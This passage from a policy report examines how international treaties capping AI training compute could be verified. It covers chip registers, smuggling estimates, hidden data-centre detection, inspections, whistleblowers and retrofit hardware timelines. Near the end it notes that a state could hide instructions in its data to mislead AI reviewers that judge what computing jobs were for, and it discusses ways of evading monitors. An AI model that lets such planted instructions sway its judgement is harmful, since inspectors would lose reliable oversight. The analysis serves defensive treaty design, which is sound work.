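Such sites would also suit evaluations of finished models. Scher and colleagues propose that the agreement's technical staff run these evaluations at the agreement's own facilities or at monitored data centres. Governments might receive a summary of the results but would get no access to another country's model without the owner's permission. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, if secure chips are scarce, they be used only for evaluations, leaving the training run unverified. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use, perhaps by comparing its fingerprint with records from the national data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluations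 is at an early stage, so even an untampered test at a secure site could be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

Capped training runs are a harder case for joint or neutral-site centres. The centres could train models that both states want, such as one for shared safety research, but they make less sense for a company's next commercial model unless the treaty bans such training everywhere else. A centre with 10,000 H100s could complete about twelve runs of 10^25 FLOP a year.

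Military work and most everyday AI services are unsuited to a shared site. A military won't put its plans at a site shared with a rival, and customers' questions contain private data that would have to be sent abroad. There is also far too much of this work for a shared site to handle. Even a centre with 100,000 chips would hold only about 0.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

The other 99.5 per cent would still need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors can rule out a large forbidden job in a building if they account for nearly all the significant computing there, but the inspectors can't rule one out in other buildings. Both states could follow every rule at the joint centre while one of them trained a forbidden model elsewhere on undeclared chips.

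## What can only inspectors and intelligence services find?

A monitoring device can report only on its own chip. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the success of verification depends on finding hidden capacity, because otherwise inspectors monitor only the computing that a state chooses to show them.

Chip features and attached devices leave five gaps. The table gives a rough judgment of how much the hardware helps with each one and what access inspectors would need.

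| Gap | Effect of hardware on the need for inspection | Access inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Older chips with no monitoring features | Leaves it. Inspectors have to find a chip before anyone can fit a device to it. | Sales records, and the buildings where owners keep chips |
| Secret production | Leaves it. A secret factory would omit the features. | Chip factories, packaging plants and key suppliers |
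| Diverted chips | Reduces it. A chip that needs a licence is of little use to a smuggler while the lock holds. | Customs and shipping records, declared sites, scrapyards |
| Hidden data centres | Removes it for chips with working locks, leaves it for all others | None for satellites. Otherwise electricity records, and suspected sites at short notice. |
| Tampering that leaves only physical signs | Reduces it. Sensors narrow the search, but somebody has to look. | The chips, their seals, camera recordings, and a laboratory for samples |

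A rival won't easily grant all of this access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose permission they need. A state can use satellites, customs records, financial data, energy data and whistleblowers without the other side's approval, but it needs consent to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two methods, tracking chips and having them report violations, depend on rules for how manufacturers build them.

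### Counting the chips that already exist

Most chips now in use predate any treaty, so inspectors would have to begin with a census. Each state would declare its chips, and the other would compare the list with the makers' sales records and count the chips at randomly chosen sites. Scher and Thiergart think a register of owners and locations would be feasible in under a year.

Some of the counting would be easy. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the AI computing power it tracked at the end of 2025. But of the 20.2 million chips in the estimate cited earlier, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a company and only about 3 million, or 15 per cent, to specific buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also points out that most leading developers don't own the chips they use.

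Koopmanschap and Barten divide the other 4.5 million into about 1.1 million attributed to China and 3.4 million with other owners, some small known companies and some unknown. They expect that more work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Epoch AI (2026) attributes all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, so an American inspector starting from these figures wouldn't know which companies to visit.

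Smuggling makes China's total even harder to establish. US export controls have barred the best AI chips from China since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated how many had reached the country anyway by the end of 2025. One estimate, based on indictments and press investigations about chips that left legitimate supply chains, has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s). Another, based on reports of how many dealers in China sold such chips and in what quantities, is about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

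The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI estimated it at 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion. If China declared 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, American inspectors couldn't tell from this evidence whether that was all of them or less than a fifth. The Chinese government may not know either, since private dealers handled many of the sales. An amnesty for owners who come forward would probably improve the count, though Washington might object to forgiving them.

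China would have a different problem in the United States, where it knows the main owners but the number of chips is huge. A 1 per cent error in a count of 10 million chips is 100,000 chips.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

New chips are easier to track because inspectors can follow them from the start. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. Anyone who sold a chip would have to update the register, and cameras at declared sites would make it harder to move chips between inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that users with few chips could be exempt, which would spare universities and small firms. The limit has to be low, because a state could try to exempt a large stock by dividing it among many nominal owners.

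Comparing shipments with the chips on site can expose a large loss quickly. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the diversion of the other 50,000 as alleged rather than proven, since they may never have gone to China. The discrepancy is five times the size of the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, but the count did not show where the chips were.

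Trade records can help find diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found some in government records covering only six months, and considers its count almost certainly too low. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 analysis of trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying Blue Lantern, a US programme in which officials check arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

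A Huawei chip that travels from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre leaves no customs record because it never crosses a border. Inspectors would need the factory's own shipping documents and some way to check that they were complete.

Inspectors counting chips can also check for tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material and examines them when it returns, and seals on servers could work the same way. A device can report that a chip has stopped communicating, but somebody has to open the rack to see whether the chip's enclosure has a crack or a drill hole.

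### Factories and their suppliers

Secret chip factories are less of a worry for now. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the work is too complex and large-scale for anyone to build another plant covertly today. If limits fall so low that simpler chips matter, secret factories become more feasible, but they would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

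A country could also make more chips at a known factory than it declares. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate the factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines. They could also take some half-finished chips off the production line to check for the agreed features. But estimates of capacity are too rough for inspectors to catch modest cheating. If Huawei makes 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and the inspectors' estimate is 5 per cent too low, 75,000 chips could go undeclared without the inspectors noticing. Those chips would have as much computing power as 44,000 H100s.

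Inspectors would therefore have to count finished chips as they leave the factory and compare the total with deliveries of a part that every chip needs. High-bandwidth memory is a good candidate because few companies make it. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. If so, memory supplies would set a fairly firm limit on Chinese chip production, provided inspectors could also visit China's own memory makers.

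The United States and China couldn't settle all this between themselves, because Chinese inspectors would have to enter TSMC's factories in Taiwan to verify American chip totals where the chips are made. That is hard to imagine while China claims the island.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Chips missing from the register must be kept somewhere, and they use electricity and give off heat when running. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs weaken as a data centre gets smaller. The last column assumes H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed.

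| H100-class chips | Power | Visible cooling | What else looks similar | Computing in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Few buildings of that size | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

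Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. Ten thousand chips fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence services may do better. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared images, because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask.

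Electricity records can narrow the search, since a data centre draws a lot of power and uses almost as much at night as during the day. But smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified use power in the same way. Inspectors also need the cooperation of the electricity company, which answers to the rival government. Sensors that detect vibration or noise have to be near the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

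All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide one, inspectors can't fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

A patient state also needs fewer chips. About 7,900 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in a year at a site using less than 10 megawatts. If better algorithms force regulators to cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year, as in the earlier example, a year-long run at the cap would take about 2,600 chips after one year and 880 after two. By then the site could have the same cooling equipment as a supermarket. Newer chips would shrink the site further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

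Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limit on computing power is lowered. Inspectors check monitored chips individually, so a lower limit makes that work more expensive but not impossible. Chip factories remain few and large. Hidden data centres, however, get smaller as the limit falls, and more ordinary buildings resemble them.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for data centres. They say over 80 per cent of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would mostly turn up irrelevant ones, including some that run sensitive government networks. If every new chip enters the register, inspectors need to search only once, for the chips that were hidden when the treaty began. That stock can't grow, but better algorithms would make it more useful over time.

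### Inspections at short notice

When a satellite image looks suspicious, somebody still has to visit the building. The draft ban on superintelligence described earlier would give a country 24 hours to open a suspected site. During that time, foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. A quota like New START's would avoid this problem.

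At a suspected site, inspectors mainly need to see whether the building contains AI chips and how many. They don't need to read any code, which might make a visit to a military base slightly easier to accept. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities.

A state could also hide undeclared chips in a secret room at a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors obtain the building's plans and visit during construction to confirm that it matches them, as nuclear inspectors do. They also suggest using records from companies that supply data centres with specialized equipment. A state that ordered cooling for 20,000 chips but declared only 10,000 would need to explain the difference.

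### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people. They consider these three the closest to ready because none needs new technology, but they are unsure how reliable these layers would be.

| Method | Readiness | Dependence on insiders' loyalty | Need for the inspected state's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with many precedents | High. Somebody has to decide to report the violation. | Not essential, but important |
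| Interviews | Simple, with precedents | Lower. Loyal staff may still give something away. | Essential |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Varies. Human sources have to betray the project, but intercepted messages don't require that. | None |

A large secret project involves many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 94 per cent. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Careful vetting that cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent would have about the same effect, even with 287 people. A government that picks its staff for loyalty and watches them closely can therefore keep even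 a fairly large project secret.

Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. The US financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million. American law protected them, but a Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret cluster would probably be committing a serious crime, as would an American who told Chinese inspectors about a secret military one. The draft ban would require states to protect such people and offer them and their families asylum.

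Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing as a method that needs no permission from the suspected state. Baker and colleagues agree it can work that way, but think important parts of a good programme require cooperation. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, so that a government couldn't simply cut off contact. Employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, which would help them recognise a false entry.

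Inspectors can interview people in the hope that someone will accidentally reveal a violation. The two states would agree on a narrow set of questions to protect other secrets. Staff could rehearse a false story, but a large group may struggle to keep it consistent. More reliable lie detectors would help, though Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

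AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres. It argues that hiding an unapproved training run would then be like trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. That is plausible at declared sites, but inspectors can't question staff at a laboratory they don't know exists.

Intelligence services can look for such a laboratory without asking permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. Their evidence is harder to use, because other governments can't easily check it and publishing it may expose the source. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weaker intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations.

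Human sources can also expose attacks on the hardware. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because such a change needs several levels of approval. A state that wanted to add a hardware trojan would have to trust all of them or find a way around the usual process.

AI may weaken all of these methods by reducing the number of people a secret project needs. Baker and colleagues expect that such a project would still need some people, for example to run the organization and maintain the data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and try to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would also know about the violation.

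## How long would such a system take to build?

Inspectors could start visiting data centres soon after a treaty was signed, but most of the hardware for checking what the chips are computing isn't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed down. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. David claims no expertise, but the draft ban on superintelligence has a similar rule that chips must be turned off if monitoring isn't good enough. The time it takes to build the hardware therefore affects how much computing the two states would have to give up in the meantime.

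### What is ready, and for whom

Ansari graded 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, and those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" ones exist only as concepts. Ansari assigned the grades from published work, without a panel of experts, and notes that secret projects could be further along.

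A mechanism that can be deployed may still be of little use against a state, so the table groups measures by what it would take to install them.

| Group | Examples | Ansari's grade | Main weakness against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | Inspections, electricity meters, trade records | Currently deployable | They give little evidence of what a chip is computing. |
| Added to installed machines | Network taps, slow links between pods, a sealed room for re-running jobs | Near-term for limits on links between chips; taps not graded | Nobody has built the whole system. |
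| Needing new chips | Protected operation counters, guarantee processors, off-switches | Requires R&D | Nobody has made the purpose-built designs, and old chips lack them. |

Ansari's main finding is a mismatch between the mechanisms treaties need and those that are ready. Four of the six mechanisms at the core of Ansari's treaty system still require R&D: on-chip counters, proofs of training, guarantee processors and off-switches. The other two are physical inspections and controls on the chip supply chain. Cloud companies' billing records are ready today but of little use in a treaty.

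The mismatch mostly concerns features inside the chip. Ansari also rates power monitoring and chip registers as a good fit for a treaty. Coarse power monitoring is deployable, and chip registers are near-term. Network taps aren't among the 20 mechanisms, so the grades leave out the most detailed plan for working with existing chips.

Even the measures in the first group have limits. Ansari found no published figures for how often other work would be mistaken for AI training based on power readings. Ansari also cites Brundage and colleagues, who describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, which is roughly what a treaty between rivals needs. Brundage and colleagues consider this level not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.

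### Weeks, years or most of a decade

The usual estimate for new chips, from the 2024 CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips*, is 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop the features, then about four years for the chips to become widespread enough. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought states could verify data centres within a few years. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for equipment that states could deploy in weeks or months.

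| Source | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | New on-chip features | 18 months to 4 years, plus about 4 years to spread |
| Ansari | The most critical treaty mechanisms | 6 to 8 years or more |
| Harack and colleagues | Verification in data centres | Within a few years |
| Cankaya | Taps on copper links | At least 1 year before manufacturing starts |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* | One demonstration tap | A few months for a small team |
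| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | Deploying the retrofit | Weeks or months, as a design goal |

The last figure is a requirement for the equipment, not a forecast. It also assumes that suppliers already exist and can increase production quickly, which some may not be able to do. Cankaya thinks there could be a shortage of optical circuit switches, which would let inspectors sample many fibres in turn. The power filters mentioned earlier are still mostly made by hand.

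If demonstrating a tap takes six months, testing it against attacks and redesigning it takes a year, and manufacturing and installing it takes another six months, the first monitored data centres would be ready in two years. That is a guess, and probably a fairly optimistic one, but building and installing taps would still be much faster than waiting for new chips.

If chip firms started in January 2027, the new features would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to the CNAS estimate. Ansari compares this with the period in which a few allied countries still make nearly all advanced chips and can therefore insist on such features. Ansari estimates that this period will end in about 2032 in the pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic one.

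That deadline matters most if the United States wants to impose the features on chips it exports. In a mutual treaty, China would have to agree to put them in its own chips anyway. But the spread of chipmaking would still cause delays, because each new manufacturer would add another design for the other side to check.

Algorithms may set a tighter deadline. In the earlier example, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP has to keep falling to limit the same capability. By mid-2032 it would be about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in about ten weeks. By the end of 2034, the same chips could do a run at the even lower cap in under five days. Nobody knows whether that pace will continue. If it does, by the time the new chips arrived, a cheating state would need only old chips without the features, in a building about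 as conspicuous as an ordinary business.

### Replace the chips or add to them?

Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI now counts would cost about $606 billion. This figure is rough because the count includes both cheaper and more expensive chips.

The next table compares this with the low-trust draft's cost targets for a retrofit, on which it expects political and commercial acceptance to depend.

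| | 4 million chips | 20.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every chip | $120 billion | $606 billion |
| Retrofit at 10 per cent | $12 billion | $61 billion |
| Retrofit at 1 per cent | $1.2 billion | $6.1 billion |

These percentages are targets, and nobody has published a full budget. The parts for taps at the edge of the building should cost far less. Cankaya's estimate of $885,000 for a site with 200,000 chips already allows for 100 times the expected traffic. If all 20.2 million chips were at sites of that size, the parts would cost about $89 million. Most of the money would go on everything else, including guards, shielding, sealed rooms and any taps inside the data centre.

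Replacement looks cheaper if states wait for chips to wear out, because operators would be buying new ones anyway. Aarne and Petrie put the cost of security features at about 5 per cent of a device's price, or $30 billion for 20.2 million chips. The drawback is that waiting takes longer. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips made before these features were introduced would provide only a sixteenth of the total after four years. But all 20.2 million would still exist unless somebody had scrapped them, and a large training run needs about 10,000.

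Factory capacity also limits how fast a country can replace its chips. Huawei will have made about 2.3 million Ascend chips in 2025 and 2026. Replacing them would take all of its Ascend production for about 18 months at the 2026 rate.

If the alternative is to keep the chips switched off, even an expensive retrofit could pay for itself quickly. Cankaya gives an example in which a unit of 256 chips, busy all day, earns $100,000 a day by running a model for customers who pay $2 per million tokens. A site with 100,000 chips would then earn about $39 million a day. A retrofit at 10 per cent of the chips' value would cost $300 million, or about eight days' earnings. If real earnings were a tenth as high, the retrofit would take about 11 weeks to pay for itself.

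### What people are building in 2026

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports one of the few experiments on real AI hardware. After initial tests on Nvidia H200 chips, the company estimated that overwriting everything stored on a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. Leaving out the disks would reduce this to about 43 minutes. A monthly wipe would take up about 3 per cent of the machine's working time with disks and 0.1 per cent without them. Inspectors might prefer to remove or seal the disks.

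Other parts of the retrofit already exist separately. Cankaya describes a network card, developed in Germany, whose circuits are configured in a secure facility after the chip leaves the factory, which makes it harder to hide a trojan in advance. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO secrets. This approval is good evidence that one side can build network hardware it trusts, but it doesn't show that a rival would trust it.

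The low-trust draft also points to TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a small "sentry" checks a larger processor's work before letting any results out. The sentry is only 3,543 lines of hardware code, so engineers might be able to prove it correct. TrustGuard relies on a single trusted sentry, but a treaty would need separate checking devices for the two states.

The missing component closest to being ready to build is a gateway that removes hidden messages from network traffic using fixed circuits instead of software. The draft calls it one of the most "shovel-ready" engineering problems, but nobody has built one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests that a first demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway and one checking server.

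Government money is going into related hardware, mostly for other purposes. The US Department of Defense (DoD) has a project called GUARD to build a prototype secure GPU from mature commercial technology. According to DoD's *Secure Edge* (2025), it is meant for small, low-power systems that run AI outside data centres. It should keep outsiders from interfering with the processor or extracting its secrets. Some of that protection might carry over to a treaty chip, but GUARD is designed for owners who can be trusted, and a treaty can't rely on that trust.

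Britain's ARIA, which commissioned the flexHEG reports, is spending nearly £50 million on a programme to help AI agents deal with one another securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* includes "new roots of trust anchored in the physical world", and ARIA has told applicants it is interested in tamper-resistant hardware. It offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting three to 18 months (ARIA, 2026). Grants of that size could pay for useful work on enclosures, but developing an AI chip costs far more. ARIA also funded 14 short exploratory projects between December 2025 and February 2026, but judging by their titles, none was about verifying AI chips.

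As of April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or Petrie's embedded off-switches, or tested either against physical attack. No outside team seems to have published results from attacking a prototype of the low-trust retrofit. So far its critics have worked on paper, which the draft describes as a stage to complete before laboratory testing. Commercial confidential computing, by contrast, is on sale, and its weaknesses became public because outsiders have repeatedly attacked it.

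The draft proposes a good test for any prototype, which is whether a hostile team can run a significant amount of undeclared work on the monitored machines and get the results out. A state would want to see several teams fail at this before relying on the system. It might also want its own intelligence agency to try, though the agency may not tell the other side what it finds.

### How AI changes the schedule

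AI could shorten some of the most labour-intensive expert work. Baker and colleagues, for example, think AI may make it cheaper to prove mathematically that a design is correct.

Such proofs would suit rivals well, because each could read the specification and run its own proof checker instead of trusting the AI that wrote the proofs. Software for a tap, a guarantee processor or the sealed room would be an obvious candidate for them.

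The specification would still be hard to write, because a treaty device would need a proof that it can't send a false report. Even that proof wouldn't rule out a trojan in the chip that runs the software.

AI also helps attackers, and the low-trust draft assumes that states will use it for hacking. A state that found a flaw in treaty equipment this way would have no reason to report it. If both states have to approve every update, fixes could take even longer than in ordinary software.

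Inspectors may depend on AI too. The draft suggests using AI reviewers to judge what a computing job was for, but a state could hide instructions in its data to mislead them. The draft leaves open whether these reviewers will become harder to fool as AI improves.

The best response is probably to keep the permanent parts very simple and put anything complicated where the states can replace it. The low-trust draft does this by separating the taps, which only record hashes, from the computers that later examine the evidence. Those computers can run better software each year and recheck old records, so a cheating state would have to evade future inspection tools as well as present ones.

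The two states could therefore install taps before the methods for judging the evidence are finished, as long as the inspected state keeps the data behind the hashes. Inspectors might then discover a first-year violation in the third year. The cheating state would already have its model by then, but it would have had to risk detection without knowing how good the inspectors' software would become.
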